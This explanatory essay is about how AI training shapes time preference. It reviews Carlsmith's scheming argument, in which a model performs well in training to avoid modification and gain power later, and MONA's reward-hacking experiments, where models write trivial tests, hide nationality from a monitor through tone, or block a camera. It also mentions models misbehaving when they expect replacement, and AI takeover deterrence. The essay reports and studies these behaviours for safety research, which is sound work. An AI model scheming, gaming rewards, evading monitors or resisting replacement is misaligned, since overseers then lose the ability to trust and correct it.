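Suppose a robot in training has to carry a parcel to an office, and the episode ends when it arrives. The short route takes 10 steps and earns a reward of 10. The long route takes 30 steps and earns 12, because the robot can pick up a second parcel on the way. At γ = 1, the long route is better. At γ = 0.99, the short route is worth about 9.0 and the long one about 8.9, so training favours the short route. The two routes are worth the same when γ is about 0.991.

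Robots with different goals could have learned to take the short route. One might have a pure time preference of 1% per step. Another might not discount at all but subtract 0.12 for each step because someone in the office is waiting, which makes the short route worth 8.8 and the long one 8.4. A third might have a habit of turning left at the first corner. If the developers varied the lengths and rewards of the routes, they could tell these robots apart within an episode, and training would favour the one whose choices best matched the discounted returns.

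Now suppose that if the robot signs a form today, a second parcel will reach the office in a month with no further effort from the robot. If each step lasts a second, the robot with the time preference gives the parcel practically no weight. The robot that dislikes only the steps it spends working gives it full weight, and the robot with the habit may have no preference about it. A 30-step episode gives the algorithm no information about which of these robots it has produced.

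Events after the episode also don't affect the robot's training. Suppose the short route has two versions, one through the lobby and one through a fire door, which the robot leaves open. That night a water pipe near the door freezes and bursts. Both versions take 10 steps and earn 10, and the episode ended hours before the pipe burst, so they have the same return at every γ. Raising or lowering γ therefore wouldn't change how much reason the robot has to close the door.

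## What training on short tasks teaches about the long run

As the burst pipe illustrates, training by reward gives a system no direct signal about how much to care about events after the algorithm has counted the reward. This makes the training myopic, but the resulting system's goal need not be. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training only in order to gain power later, compares training with evolution. Evolution has been running for only a few billion years, so it can't have selected people for the effects of their actions a trillion years from now, yet some people try to influence events on that scale. Similarly, a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins within ten minutes might come to want coins within ten minutes, or coins over all time. As long as its actions affect only those ten minutes, the model would act the same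 way under either goal.

The goals lead to different behavior when the model can give up coins now for more coins later. Suppose it gives coins collected after the episode a weight of w, compared with 1 for coins collected during it. It would then accept ten later coins for one coin now if w is above 0.1. Accepting lowers its reward, so training on such offers would push w below 0.1, but it couldn't distinguish a w of 0.09 from a w of 0. To push w below 0.001, the developers would have to raise the offer to a thousand later coins for one. If they never make such offers, training puts no limit on w. Training also gives no information about ρ, the rate of pure time preference, over the following decades, because a model that cares about later coins could value those of 2040 and 2090 equally or very unequally.

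### Three goals that fit the same reward

Suppose developers train a language model to repair software. Each episode lasts an hour, and the model gets a reward of 1 if the program passes its tests at the end.

The model could learn to want the tests to pass by the end of the hour, which would be a myopic goal. A goal can also be limited to the episode without referring to time. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a model cares whether its answer is honest but not about the answer's consequences.

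The model could instead learn to want the program to work. That goal would have no one-hour limit, even though the model learned it on hour-long tasks. Once the model had more freedom, it might work to prevent a fault that would otherwise appear next year. If it didn't discount the future and believed a promise that the program would still be running in fifty years, that promise could influence it now.

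A third possibility is that the reward leaves the model's existing concerns in place. Before any reinforcement learning, developers train a language model to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. The people in this text save for retirement, put off going to the dentist and argue about the climate of 2100. A model that learned to imitate them might have no single time horizon. It could plan decades ahead when discussing pensions and be impatient when discussing lunch, and it could copy the human tendency to discount hyperbolically. Training on hour-long repair tasks would put little pressure on the model to change any of this.

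A choice with consequences after the hour could help distinguish these models. Suppose the tests already pass, so all three models have earned the full reward, and ten minutes remain. Each could use that time to write notes for whoever maintains the program next year. The model that wants the program to work has a reason to write them, but the model that wants the tests to pass does not. The model that imitates people might do whatever a conscientious programmer would do.

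### Arguments for and against goals that outlast the episode

Several goals can earn the same reward, so the answer depends on which of them training tends to produce. Carlsmith gives arguments on both sides.

His most basic argument for beyond-episode goals is that goals don't have time limits unless something adds them. A model with five minutes to solve a maths problem could learn the goal of solving the problem, and nothing about this goal implies that the solution stops mattering after five minutes. The goal doesn't include a discount rate either, so a model that learned it in this simple form would have a ρ of zero.

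An episode, as Carlsmith defines it, covers a stretch of calendar time, but a model in training may track only simulated steps, words produced or clicks on a screen. Training might pause for a week, or a user might take a day to reply, without the model detecting the delay. Carlsmith thinks this makes goals that outlast the episode more likely, because a goal can stay within the episode only if it has a limit in calendar time. A model that had learned to finish within 100 clicks might have no preference about when the benefits of its work arrive.

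A model's goals might also change as it reflects on them. Training could leave it with a jumble of habits and impulses, which it later organises into something more coherent, such as wanting as many coins as possible over all time. Some people have arrived at very long-term goals by reflecting on ethics, but Carlsmith doubts that we should expect the same of AI systems. Many thoughtful people still care mostly about the near future, and he worries that those in AI safety who care most about the distant future assume that any rational agent would come to agree with them.

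The main counterargument is that training doesn't directly push a model towards goals that extend beyond the episode, and penalises such goals whenever they reduce its reward. If the maths model spent its five minutes asking the world to solve the problem within a century, it would fail the task. Even thinking about the distant future could use up time the model needs. Developers could increase this pressure by offering trades like the ten later coins for one. But training is never perfect, and a weak concern for the future could survive if it rarely affected the model's choices.

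The trades also work less well on a model that understands it is in training. If it wants coins over all time, it might refuse the ten later coins because accepting would lead the developers to change its goal. Carlsmith calls this kind of behaviour scheming when the model performs well in order to gain power for itself or other AI systems later. He gives a probability of about 25% that scheming would explain much of the good performance of a model that is somewhat better than human level, is aware of its situation, and was trained by standard methods on varied, long real-world tasks. Scheming, as he defines it, requires a beyond-episode goal, so his probability for such goals in these conditions must be at least as high.

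Training might even favour a longer horizon because it leads to scheming. Suppose a model's desire to satisfy its curiosity during the episode sometimes distracts it from the task. If it cared about satisfying its curiosity years from now, it would have a reason to perform well today so that its developers left its goals alone. The longer horizon would then earn more reward. But training changes a model in tiny steps, and each step has to increase reward. Making the model care about one extra hour would give it no new reason to perform well if it couldn't escape modification within that hour. Carlsmith compares this with trying to turn someone who mostly wants to be with his family this week into a person devoted to the distant future by slightly adjusting his brain. He doesn't rule out such a gradual change, since people have wrongly thought that eyes could not evolve gradually.

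A model that schemes must care about something that happens after training, but it need not be very patient. It gives up little by performing well in training, and like the AI that spent ten years building factories, it would think a large enough gain was worth a long wait.

The strongest argument for long horizons seems to be that simple goals have no time limits, but it applies best to a system that pursues a single clear goal. Carlsmith distinguishes such systems from ones whose goals, habits and abilities are mixed together, and he places humans somewhere in between. A language model that learned its concerns from human text might start with many informal time limits, so its goals would be less likely to lack them by default.

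### Incentives that reach past the episode

Developers can also be wrong about where the episode ends. Carlsmith distinguishes what developers call an episode, such as one game of chess, from the period over which training actually pushes the model to give up reward now for reward later. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a very simple test of whether the two coincide.

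In the test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward at each step depends on what it did last time and what it does now:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that maximises discounted reward should therefore cooperate if its discount factor γ is above 0.5 and defect if it is below. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so they expected the agent to defect.

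With a standard algorithm that makes rewarded actions more likely, the agent almost always defected. The algorithm compares the rewards for the available actions at the present step, where defecting always earns more, and it doesn't reinforce an earlier move for having led to a better situation. But with population-based training, which trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, the agents often learned to cooperate. Large populations and frequent replacement made this more likely. An agent that has been cooperating benefits from its own earlier moves, so it scores higher than the others when the worst are replaced.

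Cooperation appeared even when the algorithm replaced agents after every step, which left no time for cooperating to raise an agent's later rewards within a round of selection. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent cooperating now had probably cooperated on the previous step too, so selection favoured cooperators for rewards produced by their earlier moves. Q-learning went wrong for a similar reason, though it involved no selection among copies. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, although γ was 0. Because it usually repeated its last move, its estimate of the value of cooperating came mostly from steps that followed cooperation, and its estimate for defecting mostly from steps that followed defection.

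The researchers reduced cooperation in this test by moving the agents between copies of the environment at every step, so that each agent's investment benefited whichever agent came next. Cooperation fell to nearly the level of the standard algorithm, except that agents in small populations with very frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The remedy did not work in a simulated news service, where the system could raise its accuracy by changing which users stayed and what interested them. There, population-based training improved the system's predictions sooner, but it also changed the users faster.

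These agents' cooperation shows that an agent can act patiently even though its programmers set γ to 0, so reading the training code is not enough to establish how far ahead a system will act. It doesn't show that the agents cared about the next step in any rich sense, since they were tiny, and in the prisoner's dilemma each had a single adjustable number. Developers of large models also compare many versions and keep the best, which is a slower kind of selection. Carlsmith thinks this selection is usually much weaker than the direct effect of training.

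### Optimising one step at a time

Some researchers want a short horizon in training because it makes systems safer. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward in a way its designers would not want. The paper focuses on hacks that take several steps, such as weakening a test early and exploiting the weakness later, because people may not notice how the steps fit together.

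Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with later rewards too. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", drops them and adds an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be:

reward for a step = immediate reward + approval

The overseer looks ahead, but the algorithm never uses what actually happens later. An agent trained this way can still learn the first step of a long plan if the overseer thinks it is a good first step. It gets no extra reward for setting a trap that benefits it only later.

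Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments. In the first, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Its first reward depended on whether the tests were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both methods used the same rewards at each step, and the researchers repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

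In the second environment, the same kind of model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the information in its tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor rarely penalised this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's performance fell sharply. The same change did not affect the MONA model, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

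In one run of this experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention it. They think it already tended to avoid the subject before reinforcement learning began, and so rarely tried the behaviour that earned reward. If habits from earlier training can survive a reward that favours the opposite, then attitudes to time learned from human text could easily survive tasks that never involve them.

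The third environment was a small grid where an agent pushes boxes into a hole. It gets 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent is supposed to deliver only one. But it can block the camera with one box, push the other in, and then deliver the first. At γ = 1, this earns more unless it takes over 100 extra steps. The agent learned to block the camera when the algorithm optimised over many steps, but not when it optimised over one. The researchers could also set horizons between these two, and the horizon acted as a deadline rather than a discount. Longer horizons usually improved performance, but also made blocking the camera more likely. When the researchers made the overseer's judgements less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all.

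A system given myopic training with MONA will almost by definition earn less of the measured reward, and it won't learn good strategies that its overseers can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the 37th move of a 2016 game by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program. The move looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Overseers who approved only of moves they understood would probably have trained the program not to play it. Farquhar and colleagues think people can still detect and correct reward hacking in current systems, and they do not recommend MONA for those systems.

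The method also depends on keeping approval separate from outcomes. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The trained model soon learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. If the overseer waits for the final outcome and rewards each step accordingly, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) starts from the range of possibilities between fully separate and fully outcome-based approval, using the box-pushing task.

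MONA leaves open whether an agent would care about the long run. It removes the reward for influencing later steps, but Farquhar and colleagues accept that a system might still pursue long-term aims as part of a character it acquired in other ways. The overseer's approval may even teach such aims. An agent rewarded today for whatever an overseer expects to be useful next year could learn either to please the overseer or to care about what happens next year.

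Carlsmith describes the same possibility in commercial training. A company that wants a model to maximise the company's yearly profit can't wait a year after every attempt, so it might reward actions that look likely to raise profit. Developers who train chatbots to be harmless already do something similar. They want a model to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years, and they teach this in conversations that last minutes. If the training works as intended, short episodes produce a concern with the distant future. But those judging the behaviour can't see its distant results, so they may not distinguish between long-term goals that look alike in the short run.

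### How long an episode can be

The most capable systems now work on much longer tasks than those in these experiments. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes about half the time. The figure measures the model's ability, not the length of Anthropic's training episodes or the time the model itself needs, which could be much shorter. Companies rarely publish how long their training episodes are, so outsiders can't say how much longer they have become.

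The length of a training run limits the length of its episodes in any case. Carlsmith notes that if training starts in January and ends in July, no episode can last more than six months, because the algorithm can't respond to something that hasn't happened yet. In practice the limit is much lower. In a three-month training run with month-long episodes, developers could run thousands of episodes side by side, but the model could learn from only three rounds of them in sequence. With hour-long episodes, it could learn from about 2,000 rounds.

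Longer episodes would still make a difference. A model trained on month-long projects would have to care about the end of the month, or act as if it did, so training would teach it something about next week. Carlsmith also thinks longer episodes make goals beyond the episode somewhat more likely, because the model would get used to thinking about and predicting distant consequences. He has a vaguer intuition that a model that already cares about a whole year is more likely to go on to care about the indefinite future, but says he can't justify it.

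For a promise due in fifty years, however, it hardly matters whether training tasks last an hour or a month. No developer has trained a model for fifty years, so no model has received a reward that depended on whether a fifty-year wait was worthwhile. Any weight a model gives such a promise must come from how it extends what it learned over shorter periods, from human text, or from overseers' judgements about the future. Some current models have misbehaved in tests when they expected their developers to replace them, so models can already take events after an episode into account.

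### Building impatience in on purpose

If short tasks leave the matter open, developers could try to settle it by giving a system an impatient goal. *Can time preferences make AI safe?*, an online essay whose author claims no expertise in the field, proposes a goal under which nothing after a set date counts. It argues that deception takes time, because an AI has to think of a plan, start carrying it out and accept a loss until the plan brings a benefit. If the benefit would come after the date, the plan is of no use to the AI. The essay applies this to an "oracle", a system that only answers questions. An oracle might even tell people about a deceptive plan it had thought of if doing so brought it some benefit before the date, because it would have no other use for the plan.

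The AI would need a reliable clock, and the essay suggests hardware based on a physical process that nobody could alter, perhaps radioactive decay. Otherwise, if the goal refers to the clock's reading, the AI could gain time by slowing the clock. Once a fixed date has passed, the AI has no reason to do anything, so developers would have to set a new date for each question. They would lose the protection if the AI cared about what it would achieve under future dates. If it didn't, each question would be a separate short episode for a system with a truly myopic goal.

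The proposal assumes that a harmful plan takes longer than the horizon. That is reasonable for a person with a day to act, but much less so for software. A system running 1,000 copies of itself, each working fifty times as fast as a person, could do about 137 years of human work in one day. Some plans would still take longer, because they depend on other people's decisions, deliveries or experiments, and because many tasks don't divide neatly among a thousand workers. But a plan that is mostly writing software or breaking into computers could fit inside the day. A developer would therefore have to base the horizon on what the system could do in that time, and shorten it as the system improved. A horizon short enough to be safe might then be too short for useful work.

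A further difficulty is that if each copy's horizon begins when that copy starts running, a series of copies could in principle carry out a plan that none of them had time to finish. Copies that cared only about what happened within their own horizon would have no reason to pass the plan on. But Krueger and colleagues' agents learned to help their later selves when selection favoured agents that had done so, so developers who repeatedly kept the most successful copies might create such a series by accident.

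A 2026 discussion among people concerned with AI safety started from a proposal that developers should satisfy an AI's unintended preferences when this is easy to do, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. A model that wants a high score on its current task is a good candidate, because the developers can just give it the score. It then has little to gain from cheating or seizing control, and a lot to lose if they catch it. This preference is myopic, which is part of why it is easy to satisfy. A preference for long-term power would be much harder to satisfy, and an AI with both would be free to concentrate on power once it had its score. Another risk mentioned in the proposal is that a satisfied model might become lazy.

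One commenter asked why the cheap preference should be for a score, and suggested another, for having a tungsten cube on the desk of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The AI's utility would be

U = ∫ e^(−0.231t) × [1 if the cube is on the desk at time t, otherwise 0] dt, from t = 0 to ∞

with t in years. The rate of 0.231, equal to ln 2 divided by 3, reduces the weight by about 21% each year, so half of all the possible utility comes from the first three years. The commenter chose this figure to match the period for which the developers would be using the system. Unlike a score, the cube would not interfere with training, and it is fairly clear when the preference is satisfied. On the other hand, AI systems may end up wanting reward anyway, in which case it would be easier to strengthen that desire than to add a new one.

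This is a pure time preference in the strict sense, and a very steep one. The AI values all of history after the fiftieth year as much as about 22 minutes of the cube today. Because the discount rate is constant, the AI would have no reason to remove it.

Discounting makes the developers' promise easier to believe. Suppose the AI expects them to keep the cube on the desk for three years and then throw it away. With discounting, cooperating gets it half of everything it could want. If a failed attempt to seize control means losing the cube at once, trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 50%. Without discounting, three years out of a possible thousand would be worth only 0.3% of the total, and an attempt with a 1% chance of success would look attractive. The discount rate alone would do little to deter a quick takeover, since a thirty-day delay reduces the cube's value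 by only about 2%. The developers are protected because they already provide nearly everything the AI wants, or at least the part that comes soon.

Commercial pressure could work against designing AI to focus on the short term. In an exchange about steep discounting as a safety measure, one participant predicted that people would replace an AI that neglected the future with one that served their real aims better. Carlsmith agrees that companies will want systems that pursue long-term results, such as profit over the next year. But he thinks models with short-term goals could do much of the work that would make AI safer, such as running short experiments, checking code for faults and testing security. People would then have to judge the long-term effects of that work themselves.

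Nobody has shown how to give a language model a preference as exact as the one for the cube. Setting γ in the training code would not create such a preference, and ordinary short tasks would never test for one. Developers could describe choices between sooner and later outcomes and immediately reward the answers that fit a 21% rate. The problem that arose with the gold coins would remain, because a model that understood it was in training could give those answers while caring about something else.

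## Measured time preference in language models

Since training leaves a model's attitude to the distant future so open, researchers have tried to measure it, usually by fitting a curve to the model's choices between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later. Most studies of people use the hyperbolic curve, which the studies of models have borrowed:

value now = amount / (1 + k × delay)

The number k measures how steeply the person or model discounts. It has no upper limit, and k = 0 means no discounting.

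### What k means

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave language models the psychologist Kris Kirby's standard 27-question test. It measures a discount rate, k, where a sum delayed by 1/k days is worth half as much as the same sum now. The models' k was below 0.005 per day, a third to an eighth of the human figure of about 0.013, which puts it between about 0.0016 and 0.0043. The table shows the present value of a delayed $100 at each of these rates.

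| k per day | Half value after | $100 in 180 days | $100 in 1 year | $100 in 10 years | $100 in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0016 (most patient models) | 625 days | $78 | $63 | $15 | $3.31 |
| 0.0043 (least patient models) | 233 days | $56 | $39 | $6 | $1.26 |
| 0.013 (people) | 77 days | $30 | $17 | $2 | $0.42 |

Even the most patient models are far from zero discounting. They discount a sum by 37% over one year, which is equivalent to a constant rate of 46% a year. But k is not a yearly rate, because a hyperbolic discounter's rate falls with delay. Averaged over fifty years, the same curve corresponds to a constant rate of only 6.8% a year.

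The fifty-year column is also a guess, since the longest delay in Kirby's test is about six months. An exponential curve that matches the first row of the table at 180 days would give $100 due in fifty years a value of less than a billionth of a dollar, instead of $3.31. So we can't use answers about the next six months to work out how much a promise due in fifty years would weigh, unless we already know the shape of the curve.

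### Steeper than people, then shallower

In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) asked nine models to choose between $1,000 after a delay of one month to fifty years and an immediate sum of $0 to $1,000. They asked each question 100 times, and took the value of the delayed $1,000 to be the immediate sum at which a model chose each option half the time.

The analysis included only models that passed a competence test. The value a model placed on the $1,000 had to keep falling as the delay grew, and the model had to prefer some money to none, however late it came. Six models failed, and four of them, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2.1, sometimes chose $0 now over a positive sum later. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro passed, and all three discounted more steeply than the people in a 1991 study with the same design. The hyperbolic curve fitted the two GPT models almost perfectly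 but explained only 57% of the variation in Gemini's answers.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied models' preferences much more broadly. They asked models which of two states of the world they preferred, then repeated the question with the order reversed. Across 500 outcomes and 23 models, larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest models, the chance that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%. To test discounting, they asked models to choose between $1,000 now and multiples of that sum one to sixty months later. Hyperbolic curves fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

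Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models develop value systems of their own rather than just repeating opinions from their training text. Their discounting result supports this only weakly, because people discount hyperbolically, and a model that got better at imitating human answers would also fit a hyperbolic curve more closely.

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) reports how four families of models answered classic psychology questions, and the results fit the imitation story. On questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, larger and newer models were more often right, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly. On questions about preferences, larger and newer models answered more like people and made more human-like mistakes. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of six such questions, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three,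 and the older Claude 2 to one. Bini and colleagues suspect this is partly because developers train the larger models more heavily on human feedback. If so, we should not expect human-like impatience to disappear from models simply because they reason better.

The results of 2024 and 2026 don't show that models have become more patient, because the two studies tested different models with different sums of money. Kirby's test uses sums below $100, whereas Ross and colleagues used $1,000, and people discount small sums more steeply than large ones. A model that applied the same k to every sum could therefore look more patient than people on Kirby's test and less patient than people on the $1,000 questions. To show a trend, researchers would have to give old and new models the same questions.

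### Models that mishandle time

A model's measured discount rate is meaningful only if the model understands how delays affect outcomes. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested this with 960 investment questions, each offering a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. Some questions also set a deadline for the outcome. When the deadline was one to five years away, the ten-year option would pay out too late, so the $20,000 was the only sensible choice, however patient the model was.

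The model they studied most closely, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model from Alibaba, chose the ten-year option 47–53% of the time. Its answers depended on the order of the options, so the near-even split did not mean that it found them about equally attractive. Raising the larger prize from $100,000 to $500,000 made practically no difference. But when the question set no date, the model kept its preference after the researchers swapped the order. Someone who had tested it only without a date would have found a stable preference and might have trusted it.

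Of the 30 models tested, only the strongest commercial ones (the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3) chose sensibly 95–100% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a crude two-way rule that stopped working at longer horizons. The ability to reason about deadlines therefore seems to come with capability, but many of the open models that are cheapest for researchers to experiment on lack it.

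Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found a related failure. They varied both the delay d and the premium r, the percentage by which the later payment exceeds the sooner one, and fitted the chance of choosing the later payment with

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b₁d + b₂r)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For anyone who discounts, a longer delay should make the later payment less attractive, so it should take a larger premium to keep the chance the same. For Qwen3-4B, the fitted surface sloped the wrong way. It needed a smaller premium for a longer wait, as if someone asked for 30% extra to wait one year but only 20% to wait two. No value of k above zero describes this. The larger Qwen3-8B had the right slope, although it discounted only weakly at short delays.

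Qwen3-4B's trouble was specific to choices involving time. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, it followed expected value closely when choosing between gambles, and reasoning models satisfied the basic axioms of consistent choice more often than others. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report that reasoning made a 4B model favour the present more but made an 8B model surprisingly patient. If switching on reasoning can change the measured k in either direction, it is unclear which of the two figures, if either, reflects the model's own time preference.

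### Telling a model to be patient

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested how far instructions can change a model's answers. The researchers gave twelve models from six companies a list of eight choices between a smaller sum sooner and 20 cents in four weeks, and asked each for the number of the first question at which it would wait. This answer implies a discount factor, which could range from 0.62 to 0.95. The researchers then told the models to be "future-oriented" or "present-oriented" and compared the results.

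Only two models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, both reasoning models, moved by close to the maximum possible difference of 0.33. Several of the others, including GPT-4o, discounted more steeply when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 and Gemma gave identical answers in every trial, while the smallest Llama model's answers varied widely.

The two responsive models' choices also depended on the role they were given. Both waited longer when playing a finance minister and took the money sooner when asked to imagine living through a disaster. Telling them they lived in Iran, Europe or the United States made no clear difference. When told to act as an AI, they chose patiently, which Mazyaki and colleagues take as a sign that the models see themselves as future-oriented. The models could equally be following a stereotype of AI, as they did with the finance minister.

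*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) reports an even larger effect from roles. It adapts the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which a child could eat one marshmallow immediately or wait and get two. In this version, a copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite can eat at any of about twenty "minutes" for 1 point, or wait until the end for 2. Across 19,200 runs, about 76% waited.

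That figure is an average over characters that the researchers wrote. In any given minute, the odds of eating were 66 times higher for a model playing a child than for one playing an adult. Playing a character indifferent to sweets, rather than one who craved them, cut the odds by 97%. When the researchers removed both age and craving from the instructions, nearly every run lasted to the end. Agents that could not see what their peers were doing had odds about 22% lower than those that could. Requiring the model to question itself before each decision was meant to lower the odds, but it raised them by 42%.

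Waiting 19 minutes for double the reward is worthwhile for anyone whose discount factor is above about 0.964 per minute, which corresponds to a half-life of 19 minutes. Almost any adult would wait, so waiting shows only that an agent isn't extremely impatient. Waiting also becomes more worthwhile as the end approaches, because the remaining delay shrinks while the reward stays the same. An agent that values a reward less the longer it is delayed should therefore eat at the start or not at all. In about half of the runs that ended in eating, the agent ate at the first decision, but in the other half it waited before eating. A discount rate alone could not explain the later eating, but temptation, imitation of other agents or playing a hungry child could.

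The model also does not wait. The environment reports that another minute has passed, and the model replies as soon as the computer produces its next response. Likewise, in the money studies, nobody pays the model and there is no four-week delay.

### Changing the preference from inside

Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed the internal state of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 while it answered, rather than changing the prompt. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and the state of each layer is a long list of numbers called activations. They first looked for the layers that affect choices between sooner and later. One technique, activation patching, inserts activations from a run with one time horizon into a run with another to see whether the choice changes. Four methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, and a simple classifier using only layer 26 could tell with 99.2% accuracy whether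 the content was short-term or long-term.

They then added a fixed pattern of activations that pushes the model towards the long term, or subtracted it to push the other way. At layer 22, the strongest useful push multiplied the odds of the long-term answer by about 3.4, which would turn an even chance into 77%. In open-ended writing, the model moved from dealing with emergencies to discussing strategy. Pushing harder made its writing worse. Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, several layers before the one where the classifier was best at detecting the preference.

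Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that the model's activations arranged time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries, so the model has some internal representation of how far off things are. It is less clear that they found a preference. The pattern might make the model talk about long-term matters without making it value later outcomes more. The same layers also carried information about how reliable a chain of reasoning had been so far, so they are not specific to time. The researchers tested steering on one small model with one kind of financial choice, and they call the evidence suggestive.

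### Using a discount factor and having one

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) puts a discount factor into the rules of a game. In each round, one agent can give up an amount c to give another a larger benefit b. The two never meet again, so the recipient can't return the favour. But recipients can post public gossip about how donors behaved, and later partners can use it to decide whom to help. Each agent is prompted to maximise its own long-term reward.

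Donors and recipients swap roles in the next round, so a donor who helps now pays c and can expect b one round later. Helping can therefore pay only if γb is at least c, or

γ ≥ c/b

Zhu and colleagues proved that cooperation can be stable in an endless game with gossip if the discount factor is high enough. If receiving help is worth five times what the helper gives up, for example, any discount factor above 0.2 is enough. If the game has a known last round, cooperation always breaks down.

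The reasoning models largely behaved as the theory predicts. Without gossip, none of the four helped in any round of the endless game. With gossip and a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode helped every time and o4-mini helped 98% of the time, but the other two helped only about 70% of the time. Cooperation generally increased with γ, especially among reasoning models, which mention the discount factor in their written reflections on whether to help.

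This shows that some models can act on any discount factor in the rules, which is different from having one of their own. An accountant can value a company using a 10% discount rate for one client and 3% for another without becoming more patient. Similarly, a model that follows γ = 0.99 in one game and a lower value in the next is treating γ as a fact about the problem. Its own attitude to time, if it has one, would have to appear where the instructions don't specify how to discount, or where it resists them. Chat models sometimes cooperated when doing so could not benefit them, which suggests a tendency of their own that the stated incentives did not remove. But that tendency concerned helpfulness, and the experiment did not look for a similar one about time.

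### Why choices about money do not isolate pure time preference

Even a perfectly measured k would be an effective discount rate, and pure time preference is only one of its possible components. The most patient model in the table values $100 in a year at $63. A fully patient agent that could earn 5% interest would value it at about $95. For risk alone to explain the rest of the discount, the model would have to think it had only about a two in three chance of being paid. That is a lot of doubt when the questionnaire states the payment as a fact, but it isn't absurd for a model trained on human writing, in which promised money often fails to arrive.

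It is unclear which interest rate or risk should apply to a language model, since it has no bank account and will never spend the money. To answer, it has to imagine someone for whom the choice is real, who could be a typical participant in a psychology experiment, the user, or a sensible investor. Ross and colleagues found that GPT-4's attitude to losses changed depending on whether it played a teenager or a senior citizen, or gave advice to one. They also could not rule out that models had memorised the original studies. If a model has read that people usually take the $100 today, it may choose the $100 because it remembers that finding.

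Better questions would be about something nobody can invest. Suppose a researcher asked a model to choose between sparing 1,000 people a day of pain in 2040 and sparing a larger number the same pain in 2090, with both outcomes certain and the people otherwise alike. Interest, growth and hazard would be irrelevant to the choice. A model with a pure time preference of 1% a year would choose the later group only if it had more than about 1,650 people, while a model with no pure time preference would choose it at 1,001. Such questions would fit easily into Mazeika and colleagues' format, in which a model compares two states of the world.

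This would remove economic considerations from the answers, but the model could still be imitating people. It could repeat what philosophers say about future lives, just as it repeats the typical human answer about money. Asking about theorems or tungsten cubes might help, because there is no received opinion on them to imitate. Even then, the answers would show only what the model says, which may differ from how it acts.

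### From questionnaires to behaviour

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tested whether such answers predict what models do. They gave three open models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, fifteen sets of questions about how much they cared about their own payoff, other people's payoffs, inequality and the environment. The models then played three games in which these concerns conflict, such as contributing to a common fund or drawing on a shared resource without exhausting it.

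In their questionnaire answers, all three models gave roughly equal weight to their own payoff and their partner's. But in every game, they gave their partner's payoff almost no weight. Their concern for the environment also fell sharply. In the final round of each game, the models earned more for themselves than their questionnaire answers predicted.

None of the fifteen sets of questions was about time, so this is evidence about questionnaires in general. But if a model's concern for others can largely vanish when it has something at stake in a game, its stated patience could too. A model could also answer like an impatient person but work steadily on a long project.

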